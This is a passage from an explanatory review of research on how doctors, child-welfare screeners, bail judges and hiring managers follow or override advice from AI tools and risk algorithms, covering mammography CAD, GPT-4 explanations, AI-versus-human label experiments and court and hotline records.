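| Healthy women with marks (12) | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy women with no marks (18) | 88% | 94% |

The CAD group recalled fewer women of every kind, including women whose cancer the program had marked correctly. Some of the difference may reflect who was in each group, since the researchers could not assign readers at random. But the difference was by far the largest for cancers where the program had placed no marks. It was still large after the researchers left out six cancers that probably no one could have seen, with recall rates of 33% in the CAD group and 54% in the other group.

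CAD was meant to draw attention to areas that readers might overlook, not to confirm that the rest of the image was normal. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers nevertheless took a lack of marks as reassurance, and either searched less carefully or dismissed something they had already noticed.

This could have been sensible, given what the readers had learned. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, the program had left 6 to 11 healthy women and only 1 or 2 cancers unmarked, so between 1 in 12 and 1 in 4 unmarked cases were cancer. In the new set, 1 in 3 were, and nobody had told the readers that the program would do worse. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before.

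In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial to see whether the average had hidden gains and losses. They measured each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

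With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers than without it (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). The program had marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones.

The finding about the strongest readers is fragile. The fall amounts to about 13 decisions by six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. People picked for a good score in one round also tend to do worse in another, with or without a computer. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to how many cancers they caught. On the difficult cancers, however, the six started at 40% against 29% for the others, and some of that lead could have been luck. The original trial's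 researchers found no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently.

If the finding is real, it need not conflict with the smaller fall in accuracy among Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. Bad advice can reduce a reader's accuracy only on cases she would otherwise have got right. The less skilled readers caught fewer of the difficult cancers on their own, so they had fewer correct answers that bad advice could change.

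Patient Care reported a similar split in another study of CAD. Doctors found 30.1% of the masses that the software failed to mark when they used it, compared with 37.4% when they didn't. Their results for marked masses hardly changed (83.1% with CAD and 82.7% without). Even without CAD, they missed far more of the masses that the software failed to mark than of those it marked.

### Explanations from a language model

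An explanation could help radiologists catch such errors by giving them reasoning to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

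| | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists agreed when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over the control group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

The results are given as ranges because Spitzer and colleagues split the cases by whether the explanation was also right. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

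When GPT-4 was right, radiologists agreed with it somewhat more when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a plain diagnosis. When it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25–31% without it. Spitzer and colleagues say that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but this is true only compared with the ranked list. There is no sign that it made them better at rejecting wrong answers than a plain diagnosis did.

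Some of the accuracy gain came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning format no longer had a significant advantage. It still outperformed the plain diagnosis in a regression that adjusted for the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation (p = 0.016), so the format itself may also have helped.

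Radiologists did worst with the ranked list when the advice was wrong, even though the list put the right diagnosis second in three of the seven cases where its first was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete and discourage radiologists from thinking beyond it. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, and no radiologist gave an answer before seeing its output. The radiologists took part in late 2025, but the version of GPT-4 was from early 2024.

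### How one profession makes both errors

The studies that found too little reliance on AI differ from those that found too much in several ways, including what the radiologists saw and how they answered. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the AI's probability and reported their own, so the researchers could detect small changes in their assessments. If radiologists report a category instead, researchers can see only whether they switched to a different one.

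Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 45% and would order further tests above 50%. If an AI reports 90% and she closes 18% of the gap, as the chest X-ray readers did on average, she ends at 53%. She has given the AI little weight, but if a study recorded only whether she ordered tests, she would appear to have followed it. Such a small adjustment will change the most answers when radiologists are unsure, and the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment rated their own skill at a median of 2 out of 10.

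Dratsch has proposed showing the AI's probabilities as a safeguard, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. This could help if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and radiologists use that information well. But the chest X-ray readers already had probabilities, and they did worst when these were mid-range. The Nottingham readers also had similar information, in the form of suspicion scores.

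The timing of the advice seems to matter less. The prostate radiologists agreed with their AI almost as often when they committed to a diagnosis first as when they saw its reading at the start. Studying the films first does not seem to have kept the CAD readers from being misled. Kim's very experienced radiologists were not misled, even though they looked at the AI's findings first.

Credibility probably matters more. Someone who knew only that an AI's first 10 suggestions were all right could reasonably expect the next one to have about a 92% chance of being right (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). The inexperienced radiologists rated the supposed AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10, although it was right on only 70% of the test cases. The prostate radiologists, who followed little advice of any kind, rated their AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5. But credibility can't be the whole explanation,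 because the chest X-ray readers underweighted their AI's evidence even though few of them doubted its accuracy.

All these conditions can move a radiologist's threshold without improving her discrimination. If her discrimination is weak (a d′ of 0.5), the threshold determines which error she mostly makes:

| Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
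| 0.5 | 0.5 (reluctant) | 40% | 23% |
| 0.5 | −0.8 (ready) | 85% | 71% |
| 3 | 0 (neutral) | 93% | 7% |

A researcher who gave the reluctant radiologist mostly right advice would report that she ignored 60% of it, while one who gave the ready radiologist wrong advice would report that she accepted 71% of it. Both radiologists are poor at telling right advice from wrong. Only someone who can tell them apart well, as in the last row, can largely avoid both ignoring right advice and accepting wrong advice.

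Radiologists find it harder to tell wrong AI readings from right ones when the cases are difficult. To recognise a wrong reading, a radiologist usually has to see what the AI missed, and the CAD studies show that people tend to miss the same cancers as the program, although the Nottingham readers had found most of the AI's missed cancers by themselves. Even a radiologist who notices a faint abnormality, but is only fairly sure of it, has little basis for overruling an AI that found nothing.

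How often radiologists follow wrong advice also varies between studies. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, compared with 11% in the prostate study. The Milan radiologists may have been worse at telling wrong advice from right, or just more willing to follow advice of either kind.

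Warning radiologists to trust AI less would reduce their errors when the AI is wrong but increase them when it is right. If the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones, ignoring them all would have raised their accuracy from 20% to about 49% on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. But their accuracy on the other 28 would have fallen from 80% to 49%, and their overall accuracy from 62% to 49%.

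## Doctors told that the same advice came from an AI or from a colleague

The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment thought highly of a supposed AI and often followed its incorrect advice. Other doctors may think less of advice just because they are told it came from an AI. To isolate this reaction, researchers use the same method as Logg and colleagues, randomly attributing identical advice to an AI or to a colleague.

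If doctors discounted advice only because it was labelled as coming from an AI, their resistance would be indiscriminate, because right and wrong advice are equally likely to carry that label. The label would make a doctor less willing to accept advice without making her better at telling right advice from wrong, unless it led her to examine the case more carefully.

### Advice from "CHEST-AI" or "Dr. S. Johnson"

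In *Do as AI say*, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and short case histories. The internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Human experts had written a suggested diagnosis for each case, and each physician received six correct suggestions and two that were plausible but wrong.

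The researchers told some physicians that all the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and told the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on par with experts, so the physicians had no stated reason to expect more mistakes from one than from the other.

The physicians rated each suggestion from 1 to 7 on measures such as its usefulness and their trust in its source. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label. This penalty did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.368), which is consistent with a reaction to the label alone.

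| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rating penalty for wrong advice | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Rating penalty for the AI label | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Agreed with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | about 50% | about 62% |
| Rejected both wrong suggestions | 28% | 17% |
| Accepted both wrong suggestions | 28% | 42% |

The researchers conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. But the difference between penalties of 0.53 and 0.22 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16), so this is weak evidence that expertise makes doctors more averse to AI.

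The label had no significant effect on the diagnoses of either group (p = 0.183 for radiologists and 0.081 for the others). Radiologists who rated CHEST-AI lower apparently followed it about as much as they followed Dr. Johnson. The researchers suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought.

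The label may still have a modest effect on decisions. The radiologists made only about 138 decisions on wrong advice under each label, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

The agreement rates in the table are estimates from the published results. Each physician saw two wrong suggestions, so the shares who accepted both, one or neither give the average agreement rate for wrong advice. The researchers report that accuracy was 40 points higher with right than with wrong advice for radiologists, and 38 points higher for the other physicians. They counted any rejection of a wrong suggestion as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's own alternative was also wrong, so their accuracy scores measure whether physicians accepted or rejected the advice.

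Both groups were ready to agree with the advice, with similar thresholds of about −0.65 for the radiologists and −0.5 for the others. They differed much more in discrimination, with a d′ of about 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the others. Nobody gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so these figures partly measure how well the physicians read X-rays. Still, the radiologists' skill seems to have protected them from wrong advice far more than any suspicion of AI did.

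### The penalty disappeared when all the advice was right

Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 internal medicine and emergency physicians. In half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray showed where to look.

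The arrows raised the internal and emergency physicians' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, but they had less room to improve. The internal and emergency physicians who saw arrows and were told the advice came from an AI got 87% of cases right, almost as many as the radiologists who saw no arrows and were told it came from a human colleague (88%).

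Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed an AI's suggestions. All the advice in the X-ray experiment was correct, so the arrows may just have made physicians more willing to accept it.

This time, radiologists rated the advice almost identically under the two labels. When the researchers analysed both groups together, physicians were more likely to accept the advice if they thought it came from an AI (p = 0.007). Radiologists also felt more confident in their diagnoses with the AI label. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have assumed that an AI examines images differently from a person, so its agreement would be more valuable as confirmation.

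The researchers compared how physicians in the two experiments rated correct advice that came without arrows. Dr. Johnson's advice averaged 5.28 in the first experiment and 5.26 in the second. CHEST-AI's averaged 4.96 in the first, where some of its other advice was wrong, and 5.28 in the second, where all of its advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues think physicians forgave Dr. Johnson's errors more readily than the AI's, even though the errors were identical.

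If so, the first experiment's penalty was partly a response to evidence. Physicians had some reason to think less of an advisor that made two mistakes in eight cases, but that reason applied equally to Dr. Johnson. The comparison is only suggestive, because it involves different physicians tested two years apart, and opinions of AI may have changed in between.

### Psychiatrists who marked down correct recommendations

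*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) also found a label effect in psychiatry. In the study, 83 psychiatrists, more than half of them residents, read notes on four visits by a hypothetical patient with depression. Each visit came with a summary of the notes and a treatment recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or the patient's own psychiatrist.

The participants rated the summaries about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought an AI had written them, whether the summaries were good or bad. For the recommendations, the penalty appeared only when the advice was right:

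| Average rating of the recommendation | From a psychiatrist | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with clinical guidelines | 3.61 | 3.13 |
| Inconsistent with guidelines | 1.86 | 1.75 |

The gap between the ratings of right and wrong recommendations was 1.75 points under the human label and 1.38 under the AI label. In this sample, then, the penalty for the AI label was larger for right recommendations, which is the opposite of selective resistance. But the evidence that the penalty depended on correctness is weak (p = 0.079), and wrong recommendations scored so low under either label that there was little room to mark them down further.

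Maslej and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists relied on the label when they judged quickly. The penalty was smaller when they rated a summary's accuracy, which required comparing it with the full notes. If this explanation is right, asking doctors to check advice against the evidence might reduce the label's influence.

The experiment measured only opinions, which can be a poor guide to decisions. Maslej and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which psychiatrists rated wrong antidepressant recommendations as less useful but still made worse treatment choices after seeing them.

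### Preferring one source and using another

Forecasters show a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, report that people's preference for one kind of advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that research on forecasting has reached opposite conclusions about algorithm aversion, possibly because some researchers asked people to choose a source while others measured how far people moved toward advice.

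Members of the public also express doubts about medical AI that may not affect what they do. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same answers to patients' questions and varied the supposed author. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. In the second of two experiments, they also said they were less willing to follow the advice.

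At the end of that experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. About as many did so for the AI (18.5%) as for the human doctor (19.3%). Saving a link is a weak test of whether someone would take the advice, since they might do it out of curiosity. With 410 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of five points.

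Lay people don't always think less of advice labelled as coming from an AI. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people making sports predictions were slightly more confident when the information they saw was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an expert.

### Mammogram readers who knew who had gone first

Knowing the source can also help doctors catch mistakes. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied double reading, in which a second radiologist checks the first reader's work. Four radiologists were second readers for 220 women's mammograms. The first reader was either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, and in a randomly chosen half of cases the second readers knew whether it was the AI or a radiologist. The authors' affiliations include Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

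The second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). Knowing the source also raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%, so the extra corrections did not come simply from overturning more first readings at random. However, this estimate combines AI and human first readers, so it shows the benefit of knowing the source, not the effect of the label "AI".

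Overall, the second readers were quite selective. They overturned 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%) and only 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%).

Sossavi and colleagues also found that, for first readings of equal correctness, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. They interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI. But the AI and the radiologists made different mistakes, and some of the AI's were easy to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, compared with 21% of those about benign masses. Second readers could therefore have corrected more of the AI's mistakes than the radiologists' without scrutinising the AI more closely.

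Some general suspicion of the AI's marks would have been justified anyway, because 304 of the 420 lesions it marked (72%) were false alarms. But the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and they seem to have dismissed none that a radiologist had marked. The published counts don't show how many of the 13 dismissals came from readers who knew the marks were the AI's.

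### Physicians reading language-model answers

Experiments with language models rarely isolate the effect of the label this well. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, physicians preferred GPT-4's answers to those written by other physicians. Because the answers differed, this preference is weak evidence of how physicians react to knowing the source. Wording can affect preferences even without a label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants preferred advice written in a financial planner's style to the same advice in an AI's style, whether or not they saw a source.

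Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked five hospital physicians to rate answers to difficult questions about their patients. The physicians gave language-model answers a median of 4 out of 5 both in the first stage, when they knew the source, and in the second, when they did not (p = 0.90). This is weak evidence that knowing the source doesn't affect ratings, because the questions differed between the stages and the physicians questioned the models themselves in the first stage but received answers obtained by researchers in the second.

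Physicians may respond more strongly to other surface features than to the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports how often physicians changed their answers after seeing a language model's. The results depended heavily on whether they thought that a source cited with the model's answer supported it:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
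|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice when initially wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Adopted wrong advice when initially right | 8% | 65% |

With a supporting citation, physicians were much readier to accept advice (the threshold fell from about 0.9 to −0.6) and apparently worse at telling right advice from wrong (d′ fell from about 1.0 to 0.35). The citations may not have caused all of this, because the physicians judged for themselves whether a source was supportive, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that its source supported it. The fall in d′ is also uncertain, since even the overall rate of resisting wrong advice has a wide interval (51% to 78%).

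### When the source is a good reason for doubt

A label can be a reasonable cue if one source is known to make more mistakes than another. Suppose a doctor disagrees with a suggested diagnosis, and what she sees in this case is three times as likely if she is right as if the suggestion is. Whether she should change her mind depends on how often the source is right when they disagree:

| Source is right in | Odds before this case's evidence | Odds after it | Chance the suggestion is right |
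|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of disagreements | 4 to 1 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| 60% of disagreements | 3 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

She should accept the first source's suggestion and reject the second's, even if the two are identical. She then discounts everything the second source suggests, right or wrong, but this still improves her decisions on average. If she also knows which mistakes a source tends to make, as Sossavi's readers did from a one-page summary of the AI's performance, she can limit her doubts to suggestions that might contain them.

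Doctors also have good reason to favour a source that has better information. The human advisor in Maslej's experiment was the patient's own psychiatrist, who might know things that were missing from the notes, so some of the preference for that advice may have been sensible even though the words were identical. Liability can also give a doctor a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't make the advice less likely to be right.

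The discount becomes prejudice when the doctor has no such reason, or when she penalises one source for mistakes that she forgives in another. The radiologists who marked down CHEST-AI come close to this, because they had read that it performed as well as Dr. Johnson. But they may not have believed this, and a doctor who has seen commercial AI tools fall short of their advertised accuracy would have some reason to doubt it. A fairer test would let doctors see both advisors' results on the same cases before asking either for help.

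## Child-welfare screeners and judges who override risk scores

In parts of the United States, child-welfare staff and bail judges see a computer's risk score before deciding real cases, and they often override it. Their records are harder to interpret than the medical experiments, because no researcher arranged for some of the advice to be right and some wrong. In one county, however, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff followed those less often than the correct ones. In a large city, by contrast, most bail judges made worse decisions by overriding their algorithm.

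### A software fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff called screeners decide which reports the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20.

Two statistical models use county records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history, to estimate each child's chance of being removed from home and of being reported again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report for investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

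After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of a family's real information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each screener had seen with a score recalculated from corrected inputs. They analyzed 11,802 scored reports on which the decision was up to the screener. The two scores were usually equal or close.

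### Screeners caught scores that were too low

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated reports with these scores about as often as correctly scored ones, except in the highest band, where they investigated fewer of the reports that deserved a lower score.

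Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those that the tool had flagged only because of an error. The rate for correctly flagged reports must therefore be above 66%. It would be 67% if a tenth of the flags were wrong and 75% if half were. These rates give a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.5, so the screeners had a modest ability to tell correct flags from wrong ones.

Besides the score, screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could open the county's data system, which still held the correct records. They could see a family's earlier welfare cases even when the score had been calculated as if there were none. This probably explains why screeners noticed low scores more easily than high ones, since missing history would usually make a family look safer.

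De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these screeners had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, so newer staff might rely on it more. The tool did not show the values used to calculate its score. Showing them could have helped screeners notice the fault, or it could have discouraged them from checking the original records.

### Catching an error or ignoring the score

A screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low, because she would have been responding to their actual history. So the results are evidence of selective resistance only if screeners were using the tool.

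Screeners seem to have used the risk scores. After the tool launched, they investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the low- and moderate-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The investigation rate for reports that warranted a flag rose from 58% to 71%.

One result is hard to reconcile with this. Screeners investigated reports that deserved a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. A score that was far too low can't have persuaded anyone to investigate. The tool may have prompted screeners to read the records more carefully, or there may have been too few of these reports to show a difference.

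The correct score is also only what the tool would have estimated without the fault, and it could be wrong about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what investigators did next. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' decisions to investigate, but it can't show whether they were right to decline other reports.

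Hindsight may explain some of the pattern. The recalculated scores sometimes used information that had changed since the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If investigations uncovered some of this information, the original scores of investigated families would be more likely to seem too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

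### Later studies of the Allegheny tool

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the data with regression analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and again found that screeners were less likely to follow miscalculated scores. They also found slight automation bias where declining a report required a supervisor's approval. This requirement may have led screeners to investigate some wrongly flagged families they would otherwise have left alone.

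Other studies of the tool focus more on racial disparities than on errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than the screeners did. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call that comparison theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions before and after the launch and found that the 11-point gap between Black and White children's investigation rates shrank by 3.3 percentage points. Both findings can be true, since screeners with the tool may produce smaller disparities than either the tool alone or screeners without it.

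Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that false positives and false negatives, measured by later removals from home, fell for both groups of children. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), two of the three researchers had previously published a study validating the tool, so they had a prior connection to it. The same article describes an earlier evaluation that found more disappointing effects on accuracy.

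Randomised evidence elsewhere also suggests that scores can help staff who remain free to override them. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had access to a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and later maltreatment referrals fell. This shows a benefit from having the score, but not whether supervisors were right to override it when they did.

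### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Overrides are also hard to judge from court records. The records show whether a released defendant returned to court and whether the police arrested him again, but they can't show what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with describing this as the selective labels problem.

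Court records can't show whether a judge was right to detain defendants whom an algorithm would have released, because they don't show what those defendants would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, 8 miss a court date or are arrested again. If she had released all 100, this misconduct rate could have been anywhere from 8%, in which case her overrides prevented no misconduct, to 28%, in which case every override was right.

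Researchers can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them over something she saw that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also raises this problem.

One solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If courts assign cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' records show what happens to people whom strict judges would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their co-authors used this variation in bail data. They could take the people a lenient judge had released, have an algorithm detain the riskiest until its release rate matched a stricter judge's, and compare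 the results. They found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

### How often bail judges overrode their algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, extended this approach to judges who already had an algorithm's advice. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again before the case ended, either of which counts as misconduct. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants.

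Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Some of these overrides could have occurred because the judges were stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the 85% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Holding the release rate fixed removes differences in strictness, so a judge can beat the algorithm only by choosing better which defendants to release.

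To estimate the algorithm's results, the researchers needed the misconduct rate for everyone below a given score, including people judges had detained. They plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. Many judges released nearly everyone with low scores, so the researchers often had to extend the line only a short distance.

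Without the random assignment of cases, the estimated share of judges who underperformed the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumptions made about detained defendants.

### Most overrides made decisions worse

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) repeat the 90% figure in the published version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

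This doesn't mean that 90% of the judges overrode indiscriminately. The algorithm's scores were informative, so a judge who overrode at random would do worse than the algorithm, and a slightly selective judge might too. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what random overrides would have produced:

| How defendants are released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| By the algorithm, at the judges' release rate | 13.5% |
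| At the judges' actual override rates, with overrides chosen at random | 14.4% |
| Entirely at random | 14.7% |
| By the judges | 15.9% |

The second row is for a hypothetical in which judges still released 88% of the defendants whom the algorithm would release and 54% of those it would detain, but chose them at random within each group. The judges' real choices led to more misconduct than these random ones, so on average their overrides seem to have been worse than indiscriminate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released people entirely at random, although the standard error of 14 points makes this figure much less certain than the 90%.

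The comparison with chance also depends heavily on the extended line. If 83% of defendants were released and 15.9% of them committed misconduct, an average of 14.7% for all defendants implies a rate of only about 9% for those detained, little more than half the rate for those released. But an error of one point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points, so the detained defendants could have been about as risky as those released.

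The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used best- and worst-case assumptions for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still underperformed the algorithm. 95% of judges underperformed a more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges who performed well in the first half of their cases also tended to perform well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise).

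A judge's override rate did not predict her performance, and neither did her experience, politics or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better-performing group, but this was the only statistically significant result among eight characteristics, so it could be due to chance.

Individual results were too noisy to identify the best judges with confidence. Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% probability that she underperformed the algorithm, so this group may include some judges who did slightly worse. Together, the high-skill judges still reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill judges increased it by 3.5 points.

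Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm for similar numbers of defendants, with similar scores and criminal histories. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and warnings from pretrial staff. Low-skill judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also gave too little weight to the warnings from pretrial staff, which did predict misconduct.

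Low-skill judges may also have reacted more to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups is suggestive but not conclusive (p ≈ 0.06 if the two estimates are independent).

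In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require bail money, and less to demographic facts, especially race. These are self-reports, but they are consistent with the court records, in which high-skill judges also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often.

### Hiring managers who overrode a test

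Hiring managers also override algorithms. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. An early version by Li, Hoffman and Kahn describes a staggered introduction across 131 locations. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire lower-rated applicants.

The main measure of success was how long people stayed. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*, applicants rated green stayed 11% longer than those with middling scores, and people hired with the test stayed 15% longer on average than people hired without it.

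Managers who seemed to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average, even compared with managers who had similar applicants. Selective labels are a problem here too, because a firm can't observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Comparing managers who had similar applicants helps for the same reason as comparing judges who had similar defendants.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know something useful that the test missed. Their result concerns the net effect of overriding, so some managers may have picked their exceptions better than chance and still done worse than if they had always followed the test. The prostate radiologists, similarly, rejected wrong advice more often than right advice but would have scored higher by always accepting it.

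### What the decision-makers knew that the algorithm did not

All three groups had information that the algorithm lacked, as the chest radiologists did when they could read a patient's clinical history. They differed in how much they learned about how their decisions turned out.

| Decision-makers | Extra information | What they learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare screeners | The caller's allegations, and correct records where the score used false zeros | Nothing about what happened to the family |
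| Bail judges | Details of the charge, address, warnings from pretrial staff | Nothing about detained defendants; a new arrest usually came before another judge |
| Hiring managers | Interviews and impressions of the applicant | How long hired workers stayed, but not how long rejected ones would have |

Rapid feedback doesn't seem to have been enough to make overrides good. The hiring managers could have learned the most, since half of the workers in these jobs left within about 99 days, according to *Can Pre-Employment Tests Predict Employee Success Better than a Human?* by Criteria Corp, which sells such tests. Yet their overrides made hiring worse. The screeners heard nothing about outcomes, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues' description of the process before the tool, but they still noticed many of the scores that were too low.

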